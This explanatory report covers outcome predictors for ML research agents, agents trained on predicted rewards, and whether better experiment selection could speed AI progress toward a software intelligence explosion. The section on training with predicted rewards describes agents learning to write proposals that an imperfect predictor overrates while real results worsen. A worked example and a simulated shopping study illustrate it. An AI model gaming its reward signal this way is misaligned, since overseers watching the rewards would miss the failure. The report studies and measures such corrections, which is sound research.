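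ForeCritic's probabilities are reliable enough for an agent to use them to skip some runs. In 38% of the test pairs, it gave one program at least a 0.9 probability of winning, and that program won in 95% of those pairs. An agent could accept these predictions and run both programs in the remaining cases, though the figures would probably be lower on new tasks.

### Searching almost without running

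Lee and colleagues put ForeCritic into the agents AIDE, ForeAgent and ML-Master. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced every run during the search. The agent compared each new program with the best so far and used the predicted probability in place of a score. It ran only the program it chose at the end, with up to two repairs if that program failed. In ForeAgent, ForeCritic replaced the language model that judged the candidates.

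| Agent | Time per task, original | Time per task, ForeCritic | Speed-up | Average score, original | Average score, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 53 min | 12 min | 4.4 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 62 min | 8 min | 7.5 | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 69 min | 15 min | 4.7 | 0.527 | 0.607 |

Skipping runs saves an agent time even when the predictions are poor. Lee and colleagues also tried Jev, a general-purpose model that was right on only 56% of the program pairs. It made AIDE 4.3 times faster, nearly matching the speedup from ForeCritic, but AIDE's average score fell to 0.499, and the other two agents' scores also fell.

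The case for ForeCritic therefore depends on the scores, which are weak evidence. Each agent made only one attempt at each of ten tasks. The averages also combine different measures, and on three of the tasks a lower number is better, so doing worse on one of those tasks raises an agent's average. The nearly equal averages for AIDE therefore don't establish that its programs were equally good.

### Comparing the speed-ups

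| System | Speed-up | What the time measures | Tasks × attempts | Time limit | Cost of predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeAgent | 6 | Reaching peak performance | 5 × 3 | 12 hours | Not stated |
| Tournament, reasoning only | 1.61 | Reaching the ordinary agent's 24-hour score | 20 × 10 | 24 hours | Not counted |
| Tournament with pilots | 1.55 | Reaching the ordinary agent's 24-hour score | 20 × 10 | 24 hours | Pilot runs counted, reasoning not |
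| ForeCritic in three agents | 4.4–7.5 | Finishing the search | 10 × 1 | 6 hours | Predictions counted, training not |

The tournament figures are the most trustworthy because they come from 200 attempts per method and compare how long each method took to reach the same score. They leave out reasoning time, which was about 40 minutes per 24-hour attempt, but counting it would only reduce the speed-up from 1.61 to about 1.57. The 35% to 38% time saving is also close to the 30% to 40% reduction in running time that Ko and colleagues measured with MLE-World.

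Even a 1.6-fold speed-up sounds more impressive than the matching gain in score, which was 0.027 for reasoning alone. As in TasteVal, a small gain in score late in a search can save many hours.

The ForeCritic speed-ups are larger mainly because AIDE and ML-Master stopped running candidates during the search. The tournament agent still runs one program at every step, so it can save time only by needing fewer steps. The searches Lee and colleagues timed ended well before the six-hour limit, which suggests that the number of steps determined their length. If so, the speed-up reflects the share of search time spent running programs. For AIDE, that share was at least 77%, because ForeCritic saved 77% of the search time.

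ForeAgent's sixfold speed-up is the hardest to interpret. It is based on when performance levelled off, and an agent can level off early either because it has found a very good program or because it has stopped finding improvements. The baseline, AIDE, was also easier to improve on because it relied on its own noisy validation scores, while the agent in the tournament study had reliable ones from the start.

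The speed-up also didn't reappear when Lee and colleagues ran both agents on other tasks with a newer language model. With its original judge, ForeAgent took 30% longer than AIDE and had a lower average score. That comparison has the same weaknesses as the rest of their agent tests, and it measures the time to finish a search rather than to reach a peak. Still, it provides no evidence that judging ten candidates by reasoning generally makes an agent several times faster.

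The task times don't include ForeCritic's training, which took 33 GPU-hours. ForeCritic saved an agent about 49 minutes per task on average, so one agent would have to complete about 40 tasks to save that much time. The training pairs came from programs that Zheng and colleagues had already run, so a group without such a collection would first have to run hundreds of programs.

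## Training research agents on predicted results

Predictions can help train the model that writes an agent's programs, whereas using them only to choose which programs to run doesn't change what the model writes. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's attempts a score, called a reward, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In 2026, two research groups replaced most of the measured rewards with predicted ones. Training then took much less compute, but both groups still needed some real runs because an agent trained only on predictions can learn to write proposals that the predictor overrates.

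### What real rewards cost

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a machine learning program takes nearly 200 seconds to run on average, whereas checking ordinary software takes seconds. A language model can write many programs at once on one chip, but each program needs its own computing resources to run. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), training a model with only 3 billion parameters generally took one to three days per task on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

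Proposals for improving language models cost even more to test. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a project that tested 128 such proposals at a time on eight chips each, using 1,024 chips in total. Lin and colleagues give an example with 25,600 proposals, where testing each one means training a 486-million-parameter model for about 45 GPU-hours. Measuring all the rewards would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

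Zhou and colleagues shortened the experiments by generating artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples, on which programs ran in under 15 seconds. The rewards still come from running the programs, but they can't measure how well a method works on a large dataset.

Real rewards also leave some problems unsolved. In the 128-proposal experiment, the average result improved over 68 rounds of training, but the best result did not. The number of proposals using one of two simple ideas, such as averaging recent versions of the model's weights, rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end.

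### Replacing the run with a prediction

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 45 Kaggle contests. At each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at each of eight tasks and can write up to four programs per attempt. A language model reads the task, the program and a description of the data, and predicts what would happen if the program ran. The predicted score, between 0 and 1, is the reward.

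The predictor is the same model as the untrained agent, Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters, so the agent can't gain by copying a stronger model. The predictor makes eight separate checks. Seven are for crashes, excessive running time or invalid output, and one is for the quality of the solution. A failed check limits the reward and produces a simulated error message, which the agent reads before its next try.

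The goal of training is to maximize

J(θ) = E[r(τ)]

where θ stands for the agent's parameters and r(τ) is the real score of attempt τ. For a group of n attempts at one task, training uses each attempt's advantage, its score minus the group average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n

Attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the predicted score is r + b + ξ, where b is a systematic error (the bias) and ξ is random noise, the advantage becomes

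A_i + (b_i − b̄) + (ξ_i − ξ̄)

where b̄ and ξ̄ are the group averages. An error that is the same for all eight attempts therefore cancels out. Noise makes each update less accurate, but its effect shrinks if the updates are smaller. Bias that differs between attempts keeps pushing the agent in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible score. Bias adds a term to this limit that is proportional to the square of the largest bias, and neither longer training nor smaller updates removes it.

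To correct these errors, they also run the programs from about 10% of the groups and compare the real scores with the predicted ones. They fit a monotone mapping to these pairs, an adjustment that can change the scores but never reverses their order. For example, if programs with a predicted score of 0.6 have real scores averaging 0.4, the mapping turns 0.6 into 0.4. They start using the mapping after 200 pairs and update it after every 64 new ones. A second correction gives the groups with real scores up to four times as much weight in training, depending on how large the predictor's recent errors were.

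### Results against real execution

At least one group of eight attempts ran for real at every step, so up to 56 of the 64 attempts needed no real run. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of steps, so the total runs avoided are unknown. They tested the agents on 14 other contests from MLE-Dojo and 60 tasks from DSBench, another benchmark built from Kaggle contests, and scored them by average leaderboard percentile.

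| Rewards in training | 4B agent: GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | 9B agent: GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| All real | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| All predicted | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Mixed, no correction | – | 13.5 | 25.3 | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Mixed, extra weight only | – | 14.9 | 26.2 | – | 18.0 | 31.2 |
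| Mixed, mapping only | – | 15.7 | 28.1 | – | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Mixed, both corrections | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Agents trained only on predicted rewards improved 56% to 71% as much as agents trained on real rewards. With real runs added but no correction, they still did worse than the agents trained on real rewards. With both corrections, they did slightly better and used less than a third as much computing. Of the two corrections, the mapping helped more than the extra weight.

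The saving is large enough to be convincing, but the higher scores are less convincing. The theory implies that training on corrected predictions should at best match training on real rewards, and the leads of 1.2 to 3.1 points are reported without margins of error.

The agents may also have learned mainly to write programs that work, since seven of the predictor's eight checks concern crashes, running time and invalid output. Writing working programs would still raise their scores, but it is a more modest skill than recognizing which working method is best.

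### Learning to propose better language models

Lin and colleagues tried to teach the harder skill. Their agent, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the architecture, training objective or optimizer of a small language model. GPT-6 Astra turns each proposal into code, so the agent's coding ability doesn't matter. The predictor is GPT-6 Sol with records of real experiments in its prompt, the design Wang and colleagues had tested. The records in the prompt change, but GPT-6 Sol is never retrained.

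The project began with records of 100 real runs from 40 training tasks covering eight families of language models. The agent then trained for 96 steps on about 24,600 proposals, and the reward for each was its predicted gain. After steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues ran some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records. These three rounds added 31, 38 and 31 runs, bringing the total to 200.

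They also adjusted the rewards to discourage other shortcuts. They divided each predicted gain by a typical amount of variation for its task and limited the result to between −6 and 6, so that a few extreme forecasts couldn't dominate. Invalid proposals got −6, and repeated ones ranked below every valid proposal in their group. They added a small bonus for less common kinds of change to keep the agent from settling on a few ideas.

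In the final test, each model wrote four proposals for each of 78 situations, which combined a new task with a history of earlier experiments. All the proposals were then run as actual experiments. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary language models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both units measure prediction error.

| Proposer | Ordinary models: average gain | Harmful proposals | Diffusion models: average gain | Harmful proposals |
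|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% | −4.2 | 60% |
| Same, with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% | 4.0 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% | 2.0 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on 300 past proposals | −12.2 | 72% | −3.1 | 54% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on the 114 that had helped | −23.0 | 67% | −3.7 | 53% |
| Qwen trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39% | 7.1 | 8% |

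The trained agent had the highest average gain on both kinds of model, outperforming even the model that had supplied its rewards. Fine-tuning on past proposals did not help, perhaps because there were only a few hundred examples.

However, about four-fifths of the average gain of 17.1 came from one family of target models, Qwen3, which accounted for 12 of the 60 situations with ordinary models. Without that family, the trained agent's average gain was 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, its proposals made the model slightly worse on average, while those from GPT-6 Sol with records improved it slightly. The 60 situations also came from only seven tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate tasks would be.

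Lin and colleagues also ran a test with all Qwen3 experiments removed from the training and the records. The agent still gained 53.7 on Qwen3, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records. It had the higher average in only 62.5% of the situations, so much of the difference comes from some very large gains. The agent had learned something that carries over to a new model family, though the evidence comes from only two tasks.

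### The cost of training on predictions

The 200 real runs took 2,758 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and training the agent took another 1,131. The total cost was $56,100, slightly less than the $60,000 spent on the 300 records for the comparison models. About $860 of the $56,100 paid for predictions, or around 3.5 cents per proposal. These figures leave out the cost of writing the proposals and turning them into code.

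The 1.15 million GPU-hours in the earlier example overstate the saving, because most of the project's runs took fewer than 45 GPU-hours, and the average was about 14. At that average, running all 24,600 proposals would have taken about 340,000 GPU-hours, still almost 90 times what the project used.

### How a small error grows during training

The main objection to training on predictions is that the agent learns to make proposals that the predictor rates highly, whether or not they work. Suppose 99% of an agent's proposals are ordinary changes whose predicted and real gains are both 1.0. The other 1% are flawed changes with a predicted gain of 1.5 and a real gain of −1.0.

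If the agent writes eight proposals once and runs the one with the highest forecast, there is only about an 8% chance that any of the eight is flawed. Even then, the run reveals the mistake and costs the researcher one experiment. In training, the flawed kind gets a higher reward whenever it appears and so becomes more common. Suppose each round of training doubles its odds:

| Rounds of training | Flawed proposals | Average predicted gain | Average real gain |
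|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 56% | 1.28 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.46 | −0.82 |

The predicted gain rises throughout, so nobody watching only the rewards would notice a problem.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error does this kind of damage only if it favours some proposals over others. But a predictor is very unlikely to be free of such errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a predictive model exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the reverse is true. The paper proves that such misrankings are essentially unavoidable when an agent can behave in a large enough range of ways. It does not prove that training will find them.

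Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much real improvement a predictor can support if it learns only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In the simplest version of their model, where every answer is relevant to every question, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality and K measures how far training has moved the agent from its starting point. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise this limit, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 100 comparisons to 200 raises it by only 6%. The predictors of research results also know a great deal from their original training, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. It also assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, whereas Lin and colleagues chose their later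 runs according to what the agent had started to propose.

### How well the corrections work

Lin and colleagues observed the problem with a proposed change to NanoChat that altered how much text the model processes before each weight update. The initial records contained no example of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of about 0.7 to 1.25, although the real reward was −1.46. When the records stayed fixed, its share of the agent's NanoChat proposals grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64.

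In the main project, the first round of real runs tested seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor's reward for the change then fell to −1.66. The share of proposals that included the change had peaked at 45% and was down to 8% by step 64.

By step 128, 55% of the proposals that the predictor with fixed records rated above their group's average were actually below it. With updated records, the share was between 30% and 36% at the reported steps, so the predictor still often rewarded below-average proposals. To check that the records caused the difference, Lin and colleagues had the predictor score the same proposals from step 96 with both sets of records. It ordered 61% of pairs correctly with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

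The choice of runs mattered as well. Three versions of the project each used 200 real runs in total:

| How the second 100 runs were chosen | Average gain on ordinary models |
|---|---|
| The agent's highest-rated proposals | 17.1 |
| Random experiments, all added before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the agent during training | 10.8 |

Random proposals from the agent did worst partly because of one misleading success. A change to the attention mechanism, which lets a model use earlier parts of a text, happened to help on one OLMo task. The predictor then began to reward the change on other OLMo tasks, where it usually made results worse. Lin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the differences between the three versions could be luck. But the NanoChat case gives a reason to expect the highest-rated proposals to be the most useful to check, since training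 is about to make them more common.

New records can lower the forecast for one kind of change on one family of models. The monotone mapping used by Yang and colleagues is a more limited correction because it can't reverse a wrong ranking. In the example above, it could remove the flawed proposals' advantage by giving them the same score as the ordinary ones, but it could never score them lower. The agent could learn to avoid the flawed proposals only from the groups with real rewards.

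The mapping can still affect what the agent learns, because advantages depend on the distances between scores. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicted scores of 0, 0.8 and 1. The middle attempt is 0.2 above the average of 0.6. If the mapping changes the 0.8 to 0.2, the order stays the same, but that attempt is now 0.2 below the average of 0.4, so training makes it less likely.

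Yang and colleagues don't report whether their predictor's rankings became worse as the agent trained. Mao and colleagues trained agents to shop on a simulated website, using a language model to predict whether each purchase met the customer's requirements, and measured how the model's errors changed. Between training updates 30 and 75, the failed purchases that it counted as successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while the successes that it counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12. The errors in the agent's favour grew, which is consistent with the objection.

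They also tested Yang and colleagues' corrections on this task, checking a quarter of the groups against the real website. The table shows the share of purchases that met every requirement.

| Groups checked | Corrections | 200 test tasks | 500 development tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| At random | Yes | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Where a check should change the advantages most | No | 61.0% | 62.0% |
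| Where a check should change the advantages most | Yes | 59.5% | 62.8% |

Choosing the checks well helped more than the corrections did, and adding the corrections to well-chosen checks made little difference. These results come from one training run per method. The rule for choosing checks also relied on a small statistical model fitted to 13,248 attempts with known results. Collecting that many results is practical for simulated shopping, but not when each one requires training a language model.

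## Whether prediction could loosen the compute limit on AI progress

So far, research agents have saved time mostly on experiments that fit on one chip. If outcome predictors saved as much time at the companies that build the leading models, they could change the pace of AI progress as a whole. Some researchers think a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems find the next improvements faster, and progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware. The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments that need compute, and adding more AI researchers doesn't add compute.

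### The compute bottleneck

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more work than the last. A common measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But it says the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do.

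Tom Davidson sets out the objection and his replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a production function that economists use to relate output to labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is the research labour of people and AI systems, and α is the weight on compute, which he sets to 0.5. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise Y above α^(1/ρ) × K. Critics at Epoch AI, a research organization, point to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4. With that value, unlimited labour could raise software progress to at most about six times today's pace.

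Better choice of experiments acts as a multiplier on compute. A company that learns as much from one run as it used to learn from m runs is in the same position as if it had m times the compute:

Y = [α(mK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The ceiling is then m times as high. The table shows the speed of progress relative to today, with the amount of hardware held constant.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.4, m = 2 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.2, m = 2 |
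|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times today's | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 18.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 11.3 | 32 | 64 |

Doubling m makes progress 40% faster with today's labour, but almost twice as fast once labour is abundant and compute is the main constraint. Better choices therefore help most if the sceptics are right that compute is the bottleneck. A single doubling of m raises the limit on the speed of progress, but m has to keep growing for progress to keep accelerating.

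Davidson thinks the manufacturing figures overstate the bottleneck. These studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Smarter researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

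### Counting compute or counting experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company buys more compute per researcher, and the size of this shift shows how easily one can replace the other. They report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Limited compute puts a ceiling on progress if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

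Their estimate of σ depends on how they measure the research input. When they use the amount of research compute, the estimate is 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead count near-frontier experiments, those about as large as the company's leading training runs, the estimate falls to −0.10. These experiments have become more expensive as the training runs have grown. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

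Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, even though the second estimate is meant to measure that number's effect. Davidson also points out that algorithms have kept improving even though the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. This is evidence against a σ close to zero, but not against a milder bottleneck.

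Whitfill and Wu's model also accounts for prediction, through a factor x that measures how far small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. In a footnote, they explain that a fixed x, however large, does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. Prediction would affect the outcome only if x kept rising, for example because each generation of AI systems extrapolated from small runs better than the last.

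### Better choices against scarcer ideas

Forecasting models give experimental compute very different weights. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it is the only input to algorithmic progress that matters. In the second model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to

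E^λ ÷ A^β

where E is experimental compute, λ measures the returns to compute, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With E fixed, growth slows down as A rises.

The multiplier changes E to mE, so growth can accelerate on fixed hardware if m^λ rises faster than A^β. If λ and β are both 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate when m stays the same. If m rises by half while efficiency doubles, the growth rate falls by only 25%. If m doubles, the rate holds steady, and if m triples, it rises by 50%. An explosion is therefore possible even if progress depends entirely on experiments, as long as the choice of experiments improves quickly enough.

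In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI could automate its own development, the main question once AI can do all of a company's coding is whether better research taste can make up for limited compute. Further gains in coding matter less and less at that point because the company can't run all the experiments it can write. Research taste, which in this model includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, can still improve. If it improves faster than ideas become scarce, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

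### Putting TasteVal into the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of those guesses with a measurement. They compared each model's compute multiplier on TasteVal with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points of ECI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI Futures Model, had assumed about 8 points. With his other parameters unchanged, 10,000 simulations gave these results:

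| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the recent trend continues, that it holds inside the leading companies, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so the data are consistent with Kokotajlo's original figure. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier took 15.7 points to double, slower than he assumed, so the earlier forecast dates rest on less than a year of faster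 progress.

They also applied the trend to a second model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which examines when progress could accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point of ECI takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and that research effort has had to grow about as fast as efficiency. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep the process going. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point actually raises it by about 9%, which is below the threshold but rising.

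That 9% covers AI doing more research work, and Jaffe and Sherburn assume that it leaves out better choice of experiments. A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151 per point, so the total gain per point is

0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) + γ × (share on AI researchers)

where γ is the gain per point in how much research each unit of the AI researchers' compute can do. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. The exact threshold is 0.154, so if AI directs all the research and none of the budget goes to people, a γ of about 0.21 is enough for almost any split of spending.

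A company with a large human staff would probably fall short. If people take a third of the budget, experiments 60% and AI researchers the remaining 7%, the total is only about 0.11, even with γ at 0.3. A fully automated company could also fall short. If it spends 80% of its budget on experiments and the multiplier takes 8.8 points to double (the slow end of the interval), it would need a γ of about 0.45, well above the estimated range. If the multiplier takes only 3.1 points to double (the fast end), better choice of experiments would be enough by itself with the same split.

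Both calculations use experimental taste as a whole, of which prediction is only one part. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, a single smooth curve fitted the fall in the models' errors since GPT-4 Turbo fairly well. There was no obvious sudden acceleration like the one in the compute multiplier. The recent gains may have come mostly from other skills, such as interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

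### From one chip to the frontier

TasteVal's tasks are easier to learn from than much of the research at a leading company, because scoring usually takes under ten minutes and adds little noise, and nobody has to coordinate with other researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks an average of 7.5 on a 16-point scale of messiness, while an earlier set of tasks from the research organization METR averaged about 3.7. But they think the messy features missing from their tasks are among the most important.

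A lower multiplier at the frontier might not change the forecasts much, because they depend on how fast the multiplier grows. If messy research always halved the multiplier, models would reach any given level one doubling later, or about three months at the recent pace. The two models that worked without a visible score lost similar proportions of their multipliers. That gives no sign that messy research slows the growth, but two models are limited evidence.

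Scale could be a more serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or about 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold over three years. Much of the benefit of new algorithms therefore seems to appear only in large runs, and a predictor trained on small runs could reject the changes that matter most. The public tests of outcome predictors provide little evidence about this, since Wang and colleagues' tests on records from other environments used only small models.

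Noise also limits how many runs prediction can replace. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, a company needs about eight runs of each version for a true gain of 0.01 to equal two standard errors of the measured difference. For a gain of 0.005, it needs about 32. As easy improvements run out and the remaining ones get smaller, the number of runs needed to check each one grows with the inverse square of its size. A predictor can reduce the number of candidates that need checking, but it can replace the repeated runs only if the company trusts its forecasts to be precise enough to detect gains this small.

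Finally, choosing well can't produce a better idea than the best one available. In *AI Research Preference Models*, even running all fifteen candidates, without counting the compute used, raised the final score only modestly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that progress on TasteVal came from tuning and adapting known methods, and they warn that it may slow if further gains require new ones. Some kinds of improvement also have a natural limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level chip code running at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, which could cause a temporary spurt of progress that ends when the remaining work takes many resources to check.

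There are other reasons TasteVal may understate what models can do. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts were far cheaper than the experts', so the model might do much better with an equal budget. AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically to choose experiments well. TasteVal also tests only one experiment at a time, whereas companies run many in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the benefit of good choices is likely to grow faster when experiments run in parallel.

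### When confirmation runs keep their full cost

In the production function, better selection makes all experimental compute more productive. But a company may use many small runs to find promising changes and then confirm the best of them at close to full scale. Better selection can save most of the compute used for the small runs, but perhaps little of the compute used for the large ones.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to improve its models by a given amount, with 60 going to exploratory runs, 30 to confirmation runs and 10 to the final training run. The final run's share matches an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took 90%. If selection makes exploration three times as efficient, exploratory runs take 20 units and the total falls to 60. The company can then make improvements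 about 1.67 times as fast (100 ÷ 60) with the same hardware.

| Exploration | Confirmation | Final run | Speed-up if exploration is three times as efficient | Speed-up if exploration is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.43 |

Further improvements in selection add less and less. In the middle row, making exploration six times as efficient instead of three times raises the speed-up only from 1.67 to 2. This is a problem for a taste-only singularity, which needs the benefits of better taste to keep compounding. If confirmation still takes the same amount of compute, the efficiency of exploration could double every three months while overall progress hardly sped up.

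However, the compute needed for confirmation may not stay fixed. A company that could extrapolate reliably might confirm changes at a tenth of full scale, test several changes in one run, or skip confirmation for the changes with the most certain forecasts. The real split between exploration and confirmation isn't public. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they use their experimental compute, which would show roughly which row of the table is closest to the real split.

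### Private archives

The largest companies may be able to predict their experiments better than published tests suggest, because they have far more records to learn from. If a company uses nine-tenths of its research compute for experiments, it builds a large archive through its ordinary work, while outside researchers have to pay for every record.

Wang and colleagues show that such records can be useful beyond the project that produced them. Records of experiments on OLMo3, Marin and Nanochat reduced regret in choosing experiments on Qwen3 by 78%, although the average reduction across their five models was smaller. A company's archive could also include tests of the same change at several scales, which public collections mostly lack. A predictor could learn from those tests which small-scale gains persist in large runs. That would raise the factor x in Whitfill and Wu's model, and each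 new generation of models would add records at a larger scale.

This is a plausible advantage, but nobody has published a test of it. Archives also cover only what a company has tried, so a new kind of architecture could make many old records irrelevant. Lin and colleagues found that a predictor with a fixed set of records became worse than guessing as the proposals changed. If archives do matter, they will help the companies that already have the most compute, because those companies have run the most experiments and a new competitor could buy chips more easily than records of a decade of failed runs.

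### What the laboratories report

The published figures on how AI helps with AI research mostly measure labour, which people who raise the compute objection already assume will become plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold from Anthropic's 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. They think the size of such gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. They also cite Favaro and Clark (2026), who found that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The abilities behind these gains are uneven. In recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally did better on optimization problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

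AI labour also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. On fixed hardware, AI researchers and outcome predictors both have to save more compute than they use to loosen the compute limit.

Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on a language model, had discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is an example of AI improving AI software, but a single gain of that size is too little evidence to tell whether such improvements could sustain an acceleration in AI progress.

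None of these figures separates the effect of choosing experiments better from the effects of faster coding or more hardware. Large companies are at least developing outcome predictors. Amazon led the research by Wang and colleagues, and Meta produced *AI Research Preference Models*. Both papers describe research tests rather than the development of a commercial model.
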